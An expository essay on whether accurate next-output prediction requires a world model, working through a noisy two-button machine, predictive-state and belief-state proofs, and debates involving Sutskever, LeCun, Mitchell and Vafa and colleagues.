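# Does predicting a world's next output require a model of that world, and can prediction alone teach one?

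## The question, the setting and a small example machine

In philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal structure that represents part of the world and lets its owner predict what that part will do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. He proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on these models before taking them. Control engineers later wrote such models as equations, and machine learning researchers built software that estimates them from data.

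Large language models learn from very large quantities of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Nobody gives them a description of the world the text is about. They still predict well, and researchers disagree about what inside them produces the predictions. They dispute whether good prediction requires a world model at all, and whether a learner that only observes can acquire one.

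### Actions, hidden states and outputs

Both questions need a world and someone who acts on it. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the actor chooses an action $a_t$. The action may change the world's hidden state, which is whatever inside the world affects its future outputs and stays out of direct view, from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$. The world then emits an output $o_t$ that depends on the new state. Chance can enter at either point, so two sets of probabilities describe the world completely (together with the odds on its starting state):

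$$P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t) \quad \text{and} \quad P(o_t \mid s_t).$$

The history $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$ is the full record of actions and outputs so far. The policy is the rule the actor uses to choose each action from what they know. Zhu (2026) describes nearly the same loop in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* under its textbook name, the partially observable Markov decision process. The textbook version also includes rewards, which matter for choosing actions well but which a pure predictor can ignore.

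At each step of this loop, a separate predictor takes the history $h_{t-1}$ and the next action $a_t$, and assigns a probability $q(o)$ to each possible output $o$. Its log loss on the actual output $o_t$ is $-\log_2 q(o_t)$ bits. The loss is one bit if the predictor gave that output probability 1/2, two bits if it gave 1/4, and zero if it gave 1. If it gave all the probability to a different output, then $q(o_t) = 0$ and the loss is infinite.

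Suppose there are two possible outputs and one of them has true probability $p$, while the predictor gives it $q$. The average penalty is then

$$-p\log_2 q - (1-p)\log_2(1-q),$$

and it is lowest exactly where $q = p$. Exaggeration and excessive caution both cost something on average. Even the true probabilities leave a residue, the entropy of the output, which comes from chance in the world and which no predictor with the same information can remove. Machine learning uses the same quantity with its sign reversed. Zhu describes the standard way to learn a policy from demonstrations as maximising the summed log probability of the recorded actions. Put outputs in the place of actions and that sum is minus the total log loss.

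It is easy to confuse this task with its neighbours. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, separate the prediction of outputs from given actions, the prediction of the actor's next actions from outputs, and the prediction of the whole record as actor and world produce it together. A summary of the history that suffices for one of these tasks may fail at another. Predicting outputs from given actions is the demanding case in one respect, because it covers every possible sequence of future actions, including sequences that this actor would never choose. (Histories that agree on all those predictions make up a single predictive state.)

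A predictor has to learn from some record. A passive observer sees recorded actions and outputs but chooses none of the actions, while an experimenter chooses actions to see what the world does. The two could in principle have identical records, but the experimenter would also know why each action occurred. Zhu uses "passive" more strictly, for data such as video that have no action labels, whereas the passive observer described here does see the actions.

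### The two-button machine

Baltieri and colleagues use a very small machine as the world in their running example. Once its noise level is fixed, one can compute every probability by hand. The machine has two buttons, Reset and Hold, and a lamp. It also has one hidden bit, 0 or 1, which a fair coin toss sets at the start. Reset sets the bit with a new toss, and Hold leaves it unchanged. After each press the lamp shows the bit, lit for 1 and dark for 0, but with probability 0.1 it shows the wrong value. Baltieri and colleagues allow any error rate above 0 and below 0.5, and 0.1 is chosen here for convenience.

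An ideal observer who knows these rules but cannot see the bit needs to carry only one number from press to press: $b$, the probability that the bit is 1. This is the observer's belief state. It changes in two stages. First comes the button: Hold leaves $b$ alone, and Reset sets it to 1/2. At that point the observer can give the probability that the lamp will light, which is

$$0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b) = 0.1 + 0.8\,b.$$

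Bayes' rule then updates $b$ according to whether the lamp is lit. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, $b/(1-b)$. A lit lamp is nine times as probable when the bit is 1 as when it is 0, so a lit lamp multiplies the odds by nine and a dark lamp divides them by nine.

Here is a run of five presses. The third column is for the reader; neither the observer nor the actor sees it.

| Press | Button | Hidden bit | Predicted probability of a lit lamp | Lamp | Log loss (bits) | Belief $b$ afterwards |
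|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold | 1 | 0.50 | lit | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Hold | 1 | 0.82 | lit | 0.29 | 0.988 |
| 3 | Hold | 1 | 0.89 | dark | 3.19 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Reset | 0 | 0.50 | dark | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Hold | 0 | 0.18 | dark | 0.29 | 0.012 |

At the third press, the lamp gives the wrong reading. The observer had given a dark lamp a probability of only 0.11, so its prediction loss is large. But the observer remains nearly sure of a 1, because one dark reading cancels only one of the two lit ones. The lamp is dark again at the fourth press, and this time the belief in a 1 drops to 0.10, because Reset has just made the earlier readings uninformative.

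The five penalties add up to 5.76 bits. A predictor that ignored the machine and always gave a probability of one half would have totalled 5 bits, so the ideal observer did worse on this run, through bad luck with the lamp. Averaged over everything the machine might do in response to the same five presses, the ideal observer's total is 3.95 bits and the other predictor's is still 5. Over a long run of Hold presses, the observer's average penalty falls towards 0.47 bits a press, the entropy of the lamp's errors.

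The score depends only on the five probabilities, so any device that produced the same probabilities would also score 5.76 bits, whether or not it contained anything corresponding to $b$.

### Three senses of "world model"

Whether such a device has a model of the machine depends on what "world model" means. *Beyond World Models* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition, and Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, object that the label "conflates distinct modelling commitments". Three of the meanings matter most for questions about prediction, and the two-button machine shows how they differ.

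In one sense, having a model of a world means keeping track of its current state. A predictor of the example machine does this if something inside it corresponds to the bit $b$, or at least to a best guess at it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this sense for neural networks. A network turns its input into a set of internal numbers, its activations, and turns those into an output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can read from them a simplified description of the world that produced the input. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The world is the living room, and the world model is the robot's place on a floor plan, provided that a simple function can read that place from the network's activations.

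A network can easily satisfy a definition like this by accident, and Li and colleagues spend much of their paper ruling out such cases. If an equally simple function could compute the description from the raw input, the network has not learned it. If one could compute it from the output, the task more or less dictated it. The rest of the network might also ignore a description that is present in the activations, so a causal world model must affect the output. They cite a network that learned to predict the next character in product reviews and contained a single unit that tracked the reviewer's mood. Researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable text by fixing that unit at different values. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet their definition at every press of the five-press run without representing what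 the other button would have done.

In a second sense, the usual one among people who build agents, having a world model means knowing what the buttons do. *Medical world models* (2026) defines the core of the concept as the probability of the next state given the present state and an action. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) combines these dynamics with a state and observations that depend on it. A system has this knowledge of the two-button machine if it can state that Hold preserves the bit and Reset randomises it, whichever button the actor is about to press. Fitting the formula is a weak test of whether something is a world model. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) lists the standard distributions, plus a rule for rewards, but warns that many tasks fit them formally without serving a world model's purpose. *Medical world models* also points out that a generator can produce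 realistic samples without any account of what actions do.

The third meaning concerns interventions. A probability estimated from a record describes what tends to follow when the actor does $a$. This may differ from what would follow if somebody set the action from outside, an intervention written $do(a)$, because the actor's reasons for choosing $a$ may be connected to what happens next. Kori and Russo give conditions under which the two coincide. Every action in question must have some chance of occurring in each state, and the actions must be randomised or, more generally, nothing unrecorded may influence both the action and its outcome once the state is given. (They also need the technical condition of consistency, roughly that the recorded action and the imposed one are the same action.) Where these conditions fail, they call the estimate "only a predictive conditional". The record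 of the two-button machine can stand in for an intervention if a coin decides which button to press, but it may not if the presser can peek at the bit.

*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes transition probabilities from observed behaviour from those that hold when an outside intervention sets the action, overriding its usual causes. The survey *World Models* (2026) adds that a state that suffices for forecasting may still be useless for answering "what if" questions unless it divides into separate mechanisms that one can alter one at a time. Questions about what would have happened in a past run had something been different are harder still. Kori and Russo follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in placing them on a higher rung of a "ladder" than questions about what an action would do next.

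Mixing these meanings can make researchers disagree even when they accept the same facts. For example, a network might learn from a record of the two-button machine in which nobody ever pressed Reset, and its activations might match $b$ at every Hold. One researcher reads off $b$ and concludes that the network has a world model, while another tests it on Reset, gets nonsense, and concludes that it has none. Li and colleagues report having seen "heated conversations" in which nobody could tell what the argument was about. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to another ambiguity, between the model an agent builds from its own perception and movement and a body of structured knowledge that belongs to no particular agent. Zhu's definition, a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, is broad enough to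 fit nearly all of these uses.

The unqualified term "world model" has a stricter meaning here: an internal structure that tracks the world's state and represents how each action changes it. This definition leaves open whether the model correctly predicts the effects of interventions, which depends a good deal on where the record came from.

### Two questions, four positions

The first question is whether a predictor with a low log loss must contain a world model. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, answered yes in a March 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023). According to Metacast's transcript, he said that predicting the next token well (a token is a word or part of one) means understanding the reality that led to that token.

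Those who answer no hold that prediction can do without a model. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) treats the dispute as still central to research on language, and cites Emily Bender and her co-authors for its slogan, "stochastic parrots". Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, says that language models extract correlations between bits of language and have no explicit models of the world. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, recalls earlier systems that did well on their training material by using shortcuts, though her *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) lays out evidence on both sides. Li and colleagues only decline to assume that perfect accuracy implies a world model, and leave open what any given network contains.

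The second question is whether a passive observer can find the structure that an experimenter would find. The view that experiments are indispensable is centuries old; Francis Bacon argued in 1620 that deliberately interfering with nature reveals more about it than leaving it alone. Few recent papers on world models hold this view so strictly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* comes close when it warns that a fixed body of training data may never include the events that matter most, such as rare and dangerous failures.

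The same paper also states the opposite view, that passive data can be enough. On this view, ordinary internet video already contains implicit information about the persistence of objects out of sight, the difference between rigid and soft bodies, and chains of cause and effect, and the task is to extract it. *Generative Emergent Communication* similarly claims that people put what they have learned from perceiving and acting into language, and that a language model learns from the resulting text.

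An answer to one question does not settle the other. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun is a prominent critic of language models. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), he thinks they lack grounding, planning and contact with the physical world, but he wants to replace them with systems built around world models that still learn by predicting what they observe.

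## The argument that accurate prediction requires tracking hidden state

In the 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a system that learns to predict what people write might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that this underrates prediction, because a system can predict the next token well only if it has come to understand the "underlying reality" behind it. He agreed that the task is statistical, but argued that compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape their behaviour, so on his view a predictor could deduce them from text and then guess what a person more able than anyone in its data would do.

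Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this kind of intuition "natural, but not formal". It is hard to prove or refute because "well", "understand" and "underlying reality" could each mean several things. Computational mechanics, a theory that began as a study of the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, gives them precise meanings. Predicting well here means giving exactly the right probabilities, understanding means distinguishing certain histories, and the underlying reality includes only what in the past makes a difference to future outputs. With the terms defined this way, the claim has a short proof.

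### The proof

Take a world whose rules stay fixed, and suppose that a history $h$ has occurred. Let $x$ be some sequence of future actions and $y$ a sequence of outputs of the same length. The world's rules determine $P(y \mid h, x)$, the probability of getting $y$ if the actor now carries out $x$. Call two histories equivalent if they agree on all such probabilities:

$$h \sim h' \iff P(y \mid h, x) = P(y \mid h', x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ and every } y.$$

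This relation sorts the possible histories into classes called predictive states. Histories in the same class may differ in length and in almost every detail.

Now take any predictor. After the history $h$ it is in some internal state $m(h)$, and all its later predictions depend on $h$ only through $m(h)$. Suppose that two inequivalent histories leave it in the same internal state. For some $x$ and $y$ the true probabilities after the two histories differ, but the predictor assigns the same probability after both, so at least one of its predictions is wrong. A predictor that is never wrong therefore has different internal states for inequivalent histories.

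An accurate predictor may also have different internal states for equivalent histories. The clerk might note the day of the week, for instance. But each internal state still corresponds to exactly one predictive state, so there is a function $g$ that takes the internal state $m(h)$ to the predictive state of $h$. Every predictive state contains at least one history, so $g$ maps the internal states onto the predictive states. An accurate predictor therefore cannot have fewer internal states than the world has predictive states, and anyone who knew $g$ could determine the current predictive state from the predictor's internal state.

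The proof so far assumes a predictor that is right about whole sequences of outputs, but language models are trained to predict the next one. The proof also applies to next-output prediction if the predictor is recursive, meaning that it computes each internal state from the previous one and the latest action and output. (It does not apply to a predictor that can reread the history.) Suppose such a predictor is always right about the next output and is in the same internal state after histories $h$ and $h'$. It then gives the same next-output probabilities after both, so the true probabilities must be the same too. If the same action and output follow both histories, the predictor's internal states match again, so the true probabilities must again be the same, and so on at every later step. The probability of a long sequence of outputs is the product of these one-step probabilities, so $h$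 and $h'$ agree on the whole future and are equivalent. A recursive predictor that is right about the next output after every possible history and action therefore has to make the same distinctions as one that predicts the whole future.

It remains to show that a predictor needs nothing beyond the predictive state. A predictor that stored only this would have the right probabilities by definition, but it would also have to keep its summary up to date. Let the action $a$ and the output $o$ follow the history $h$, and write $hao$ for the longer history. Then, for any further $x$ and $y$,

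$$P(y \mid hao, x) = \frac{P(oy \mid h, ax)}{P(o \mid h, a)}.$$

If $h'$ is equivalent to $h$, both quantities on the right are the same for $h'$, so $h'ao$ is equivalent to $hao$. The old predictive state, the action and the output therefore determine the new predictive state. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) prove this property, which they call joint unifilarity, in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*.

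The predictive states are thus a sufficient summary, and $g$ reduces any other sufficient summary to them. They are also the smallest, whether we measure size by the number of states or by the average memory in bits (the entropy of the summary), because applying a function increases neither. Another sufficient summary can be equally small only if $g$ matches its states one to one with the predictive states. The smallest sufficient summary is therefore unique, except for how its states are labeled and how it treats histories of probability zero.

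The proof shows slightly more than Sutskever's claim seems to require. If an action and an output take predictive state $A$ to predictive state $B$, they must also take every internal state that $g$ assigns to $A$ to one that $g$ assigns to $B$, or the predictor would make an error at some later step. A perfect recursive predictor therefore records the current predictive state and also reproduces how actions and outputs change it. This satisfies the strict definition of a world model, as long as "the world's state" means the predictive state.

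### Predictive states of the two-button machine

Because a lit lamp multiplies the odds of a 1 by nine and a dark lamp divides them by nine, a lit reading and a dark one cancel exactly, whatever their order. So the observer of the two-button machine needs only one whole number, $d$: the number of lit readings minus the number of dark ones since the last Reset, counting the reading at the Reset itself. (The coin toss at the start works like a Reset without a reading, so $d$ begins at 0.) The odds are $9^d$, and the probability that the lamp will light after Hold is

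$$0.1 + 0.8 \times \frac{9^d}{1 + 9^d}.$$

After Reset the probability is 1/2 whatever $d$ was.

| $d$ | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability of a lit lamp after Hold |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.90 |

Histories with the same $d$ are equivalent. In the run of five presses, $d$ took the values 1, 2, 1, −1 and −2, so the observer was in the same predictive state after the first press as after the third. Histories with different values of $d$ are not equivalent, because a higher $d$ always makes a lit lamp more likely after a single press of Hold. So the machine has one predictive state for each integer, and infinitely many in total. Baltieri and colleagues prove the same for every error rate they allow.

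Suppose a predictor merges $d = 1$ with $d = -1$, and that the two are equally likely to arise. The true probabilities of a lit lamp after Hold are 0.82 and 0.18. The best single answer for both is 0.5, which costs exactly 1 bit at each Hold. A predictor that kept the two apart would pay 0.68 bits on average, the entropy of an event with probability 0.82. The merger costs the difference, 0.32 bits per Hold. In general, if $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$, merging two equally likely states whose true probabilities are $p$ and $p'$ costs

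$$H\!\left(\frac{p + p'}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(p')}{2}$$

bits. This is positive whenever $p$ and $p'$ differ, though it can be tiny: merging $d = 1$ with $d = 2$ costs only 0.007 bits. A recursive predictor cannot reach the lowest possible log loss if it merges inequivalent histories and the actions that would separate them then occur.

### How the idea developed

The method of the proof is older than computational mechanics. In the late 1950s the logicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode studied machines that read a string of symbols and either accept or reject it. They called two strings equivalent if adding the same ending to both always produces two acceptable strings or two unacceptable ones. If the machine should accept only strings with an even number of 1s, for example, the two classes are the strings with an even number of 1s and those with an odd number. Myhill and Nerode showed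 that the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest deterministic machine that accepts exactly the right strings, and that no finite machine can do this if there are infinitely many classes. As in the argument above, a machine that reaches the same state after two strings that aren't equivalent must give the wrong answer for one of them when some ending is added to both.

James Crutchfield and Karl Young began to apply the same idea to noisy processes in 1989. They used series of measurements instead of strings, and treated two pasts as equivalent if they led to the same probabilities for the future. *Tools for network dynamics* describes their programme as building minimal models directly from the data a system generates. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), the programme grew out of methods for identifying chaotic dynamics in turbulent fluids.

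The central result lacked a full proof for ten years. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, remark that the minimality of these models had seemed evident but that nobody had published an explicit proof. They gave one, along with a new theorem that the minimal model is unique. They also picture the predictive states as the limit of a process that groups together histories that agree about the next output, then splits the groups according to the next two outputs, then the next three, and so on without end. A learner that stopped at the first grouping might have far too few states. Shalizi and Crutchfield call these classes "causal states", but they use "cause" in what they describe as the weakest possible sense, Hume's, in which one kind of event regularly follows another, adding only that the regularity may be probabilistic.

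This early work did not include actions. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed a similar idea in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act for reward. Their predictive state representation describes the state of a world by the probabilities of the outcomes of a few tests, each consisting of some future actions and the outputs that might follow. The two-button machine needs only one test, which is to press Hold and see whether the lamp lights. If $p$ is the probability that it lights, the probability that it lights on both of the next two Holds is $p - 0.09$, and similar formulas in $p$ give the probability of anything else the machine might do. A predictor could update $p$ after each press without referring to a hidden bit. Baltieri and colleagues explain that the two lines of work are connected because a predictive state is a class of histories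 that give the same probabilities for all possible tests, while a practical predictive state representation uses a finite set of those tests.

Barnett and Crutchfield extended computational mechanics to include actions. They group histories of inputs and outputs into states, putting two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every future sequence of inputs. They prove that no other way of grouping histories carries more information about those outputs. The grouping ignores how likely the actor is to choose each input, since the states would otherwise depend on the actor. The actor still affects how often each state occurs, and so how much memory a predictor uses on average. One of their example devices needs no memory when every input is a 1, and one bit when a fair coin determines the inputs.

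### Belief states

The classes of histories describe what a predictor must keep apart without explaining how it might do so. The standard method, for someone who knows the world's rules, is to carry the belief state. In a world with many hidden states it is a list of probabilities, $b(s)$ for each hidden state $s$. When the actor does $a$ and the world emits $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} P(o \mid s'') \sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

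The sum over $s$ in the numerator gives the probability that the world is in state $s'$ after the action, before the output is taken into account. Multiplying by $P(o \mid s')$ then gives more weight to the states that make the actual output likely, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The denominator is also the probability that the observer should have given to the output $o$ beforehand, so the same calculation gives both the prediction and the updated belief. At the second press of the five-press run, for instance, the observer began with a belief of 0.1 that the bit was 0 and 0.9 that it was 1. The actor pressed Hold and the lamp lit. The numerator is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ for a bit of 0 and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for a bit of 1. Their sum, 0.82, is the predicted probability of a lit lamp, and dividing 0.81 by 0.82 gives the new belief of 0.988 that the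 bit is 1.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) treat the general case with inputs and outputs. They note that the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once an observer has it, the rest of the history adds nothing to predictions. The belief state therefore determines the predictive state, but different belief states can give the same predictive state. Suppose the two-button machine had two versions of the 1 that behaved identically, and Reset favoured one version on its first use and the other on its second. An ideal observer would have different beliefs about the versions after each Reset, but the difference would not affect any prediction.

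In the original machine, each value of $d$ has its own belief and its own predictions, so beliefs and predictions match one to one. An accurate predictor of this machine must therefore carry the equivalent of the belief state in some form. Tracking the hidden state means having the right degree of uncertainty about the bit, which does not require knowing its value. At $d = 1$, for example, the bit is 0 one time in ten, and no predictor with the same history could tell when.

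### Histories that agree about the next output

In the two-button machine, histories that lead to different predictive states also lead to different predictions of the next output if the next action is Hold. This is not true of all worlds. Shai and colleagues use a small example called the Zero-One-Random process, in which the world emits digits and nobody acts. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a digit chosen by a fair coin, and then repeats the cycle. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point must infer the position from the digits.

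Three of the observer's possible situations give the same prediction for the next digit:

| Digits seen so far | What comes next in the cycle | Probability that the next digit is 0 | Probability that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1 or random, with probability 1/3 each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | random | 1/2 | 1 |

Merging all three would not reduce a predictor's accuracy on the next digit, but it can reduce its accuracy on the digit after that. Suppose that the next digit is a 0. An observer who has seen 1, 0, 0 knows that a 1 must follow, and one who has seen 0, 1, 0 knows that a 0 must follow. A recursive predictor that merged the two histories before that last 0 is in the same internal state after both sequences, so it has to give the same prediction for both. The two sequences are equally common, so the best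 it can do is give each digit probability 1/2 and lose a full bit, while a predictor that had kept the histories apart would lose nothing.

This example counts against the objection that next-token prediction is too short-sighted to require a picture of the world. A recursive predictor only has to predict the next output at each moment, but every output is the next output at some moment, so the predictor has to keep information that is useless now if it will matter later.

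### Why predicting can take more than generating

A device needs only three hidden states to generate the Zero-One-Random process, but an ideal observer of the process needs seven belief states. In three of these, the observer is certain of the process's position in the cycle. The other four are stages of partial knowledge on the way to that certainty, and the observer leaves them permanently within three digits. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes such temporary states as reflecting the computational effort of synchronising with the process.

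A generator is always in some particular state and acts from it. Even a predictor that knows exactly how the generator works, as Shai and colleagues point out, must still infer which state it is in, and each distinct degree of uncertainty is one more thing to represent. The observer of the two-button machine never finishes this work, because the lamp is unreliable. The machine itself stores one bit. If a coin decides which button to press, one can compute from the formula for $d$ that the predictor stores about 2.9 bits on average. (The number of predictive states is infinite, but the average stays small because large values of $d$ are rare.)

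This machine is a mild case because its predictive states can be listed. *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) finds that a process generated by a finite number of hidden states typically requires infinitely many predictive states, and that there may be too many to list. For such processes, the paper measures how fast the memory needed for optimal prediction grows without bound. Sutskever's phrase about the reality behind a token therefore understates what perfect prediction can require, since the predictor may need much more than a copy of the mechanism.

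*Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) states that the information a process's past contains about its future is at most the information a device must store to generate the process, which is at most what a device must store to predict it. These quantities can differ widely. Barnett and Crutchfield give the example of a process that never emits two 0s in a row, and that emits 0 or 1 with equal probability after each 1. A predictor has to remember whether the last digit was a 0, which takes 0.918 bits on average, while the past and the future share only about 0.25 bits.

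*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compared the smallest predictors and the smallest generators for processes with two possible outputs in which the next output depends only on the last one. The extra memory needed for prediction was greatest for processes that were almost a series of independent coin tosses. If a process repeats its last output with probability 0.51, for example, the two possible last outputs are different predictive states, and remembering which one occurred takes a full bit. That bit lowers log loss by only about 0.0003 bits compared with treating every output as a fair toss. By the theorem, a perfect predictor must still keep every distinction that affects the future, however little it improves prediction.

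### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not restrict how the predictor stores the predictive state. A predictor of the two-button machine might store $d$, the belief $b$, the probability $p$ of a lit lamp, an arbitrary code number assigned to the value of $d$, or the entire record. The function $g$ exists in every case, but the proof does not limit how complicated it is. The arbitrary codes would satisfy the theorem but could fail the test of Li and colleagues, which requires that a simple function can read the state. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks store the state in a form that is easy to read.

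The theorem also does not determine which mechanism produces the outputs. Suppose a second machine has the same two buttons and lamp, but has a counter that stores $d$ instead of a hidden bit. Pressing Hold lights the lamp with probability $0.1 + 0.8 \times 9^d/(1 + 9^d)$, then adds 1 to the counter if the lamp was lit or subtracts 1 if it was dark. Pressing Reset lights the lamp with probability 1/2, then sets the counter to 1 if the lamp was lit or −1 if it was dark. The two machines are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities to everything a record could contain. A perfect predictor for one is therefore perfect for the other, so its success cannot show that it has identified which machine produced the outputs.

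Finally, a world can contain things that never affect its outputs. Suppose the two-button machine had a wheel inside that started at a random angle and turned with each press, but had no connection to the lamp. A perfect predictor would not need to track the wheel's angle, and could not infer it anyway. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train language models to predict text-based environments. They similarly require only that the learned state preserve the differences between histories that affect future observable outcomes. It need not recover the environment's true state, or even the probabilities of its possible states.

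In Sutskever's example, the proof therefore covers people's thoughts and feelings only if they would affect what those people write. If two people would write the same things with the same probabilities in all circumstances, no predictor of their text could tell them apart, even if their minds differed in other ways.

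## The argument that good predictions can be made without a world model

The proof that accurate prediction requires tracking hidden state applies only to predictors that are never wrong. Trained systems make mistakes, and sceptics think their successes have a simpler explanation.

LeCun's doubts begin with what makes text easy to predict. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he told a conference in Paris that a language model can predict the next word because it can score every entry in a finite dictionary. Video offers no such list of options. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames do not settle what will come into view, and a system that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average. (If the penalty is the squared error, the average of the possibilities is the best single guess. For a press of Reset on the two-button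 machine, that guess would be a half-lit lamp, which never occurs.)

LeCun concludes that success with text is weak evidence of understanding the physical world. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action, which is close to the strict definition used here. He added that almost none of today's "agentic" systems, which take actions in the world, can predict the outcomes of those actions. Much of his evidence is that machines cannot yet do things such as housework, but they might fail at those even if text predictors contain world models. He wants systems that learn an abstract description of a scene and predict how that description will change, leaving out details that can't be predicted.

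### Local rules

In 2025 Mitchell argued that the networks may work by "bags of heuristics", large collections of rules that each apply to a particular kind of situation. Her main example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. A group of student researchers found single units in it that behaved like rules. One unit treated square B4 as empty if B4 did not appear before A4 in the list. Another changed the ownership of B4, C4 and D4 when someone had just played A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. Some of these rules contradict each other and none is always right, but together they nearly always give the correct board.

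Mims, in *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’*, reports that some models use different rules to multiply numbers in different ranges, such as 200 to 210. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* explains that having a consistent model matters in practice because a system with a consistent street map could find its way around a blocked street, whereas a patchwork of guesses about individual corners may not help. In 2026, Mitchell still argued in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that AI does not think or reason as humans do.

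Local rules can predict the two-button machine nearly as well as an ideal observer. Suppose the actor presses Hold for a long time, and a predictor consists of 32 rules, one for each pattern of the last five lamp readings. One rule might be that after lit, lit, dark, lit, lit, the probability of a lit lamp is 0.90. The best such set of rules has an average loss of 0.487 bits a press, against 0.469 for an ideal observer who has watched for a long time. No rule refers to a hidden bit. Now suppose the rules ignore the buttons, because Reset was very rare in the record from which the predictor learned them. This barely raises its average loss on similar records, but whenever a Reset changes the bit, its predictions still fit the old value for the next few presses.

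A collection of rules isn't clearly the opposite of a world model. If the rules gave exactly the right probabilities after every history, the proof would apply to them too, and together they would distinguish every predictive state. The students also found that the Othello network's activations encode the board. The local-rules view is therefore mostly a claim about how a network works out the state and when it will get the state wrong. Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models partly because they have too little memory to store so many rules, a limit that large networks don't have.

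### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, study worlds that are finite automata, which have a finite list of states and a rule that, for each state and token, either gives the next state or forbids the token. Board games with legal and illegal moves are examples. They say a predictor recovers the automaton if, after any legal sequence, it could produce every legal continuation and no illegal ones. They prove that a predictor does this if and only if, after every legal sequence, it gives some probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one. The proof extends a sequence one token at a time, much like the argument about recursive predictors.

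A predictor may be almost exactly right and still recover very little of the world model. To show this, Vafa and colleagues invented a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and $n$ rows until the grid is full. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. One possible predictor ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7.

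Each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to $n$, so there are $(n+1)^7$ positions. In $n^7$ of them no column is full, and the guesser cannot be wrong. The share of such positions is

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7,$$

which for $n = 1000$ is 99.3%. Even in the remaining positions, except the last, some columns are open, so a random guess is legal still more often.

| Rows | Distinct positions | Positions with no full column | Average chance that a random column is open |
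|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 823,543 | 34% | 86% |
| 100 | $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ | 93% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | $1.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Log loss provides little more information. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the guesser's loss is 2.81 bits at every move. With 1,000 rows, a predictor that tracked the position would reduce this by only about 0.0016 bits a move, averaged over all positions. An exact predictor would have to distinguish about $10^{21}$ predictive states to achieve that reduction, while the guesser uses only one state.

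Different positions can allow the same moves for a long time. Every sequence of 999 moves is legal both from an empty grid of 1,000 rows and from one with a single disc in the first column. The shortest sequence that separates them is 1,000 discs in the first column, the last of which fits only if the grid started empty. Vafa and colleagues therefore propose testing predictors on the shortest sequences that are legal from one position and illegal from another. The guesser accepts every sequence from every position, so it never distinguishes two positions and scores zero on their measure of recall. Using their tests, they also found serious faults in networks that predicted the next token in taxi routes and Othello games with nearly perfect accuracy.

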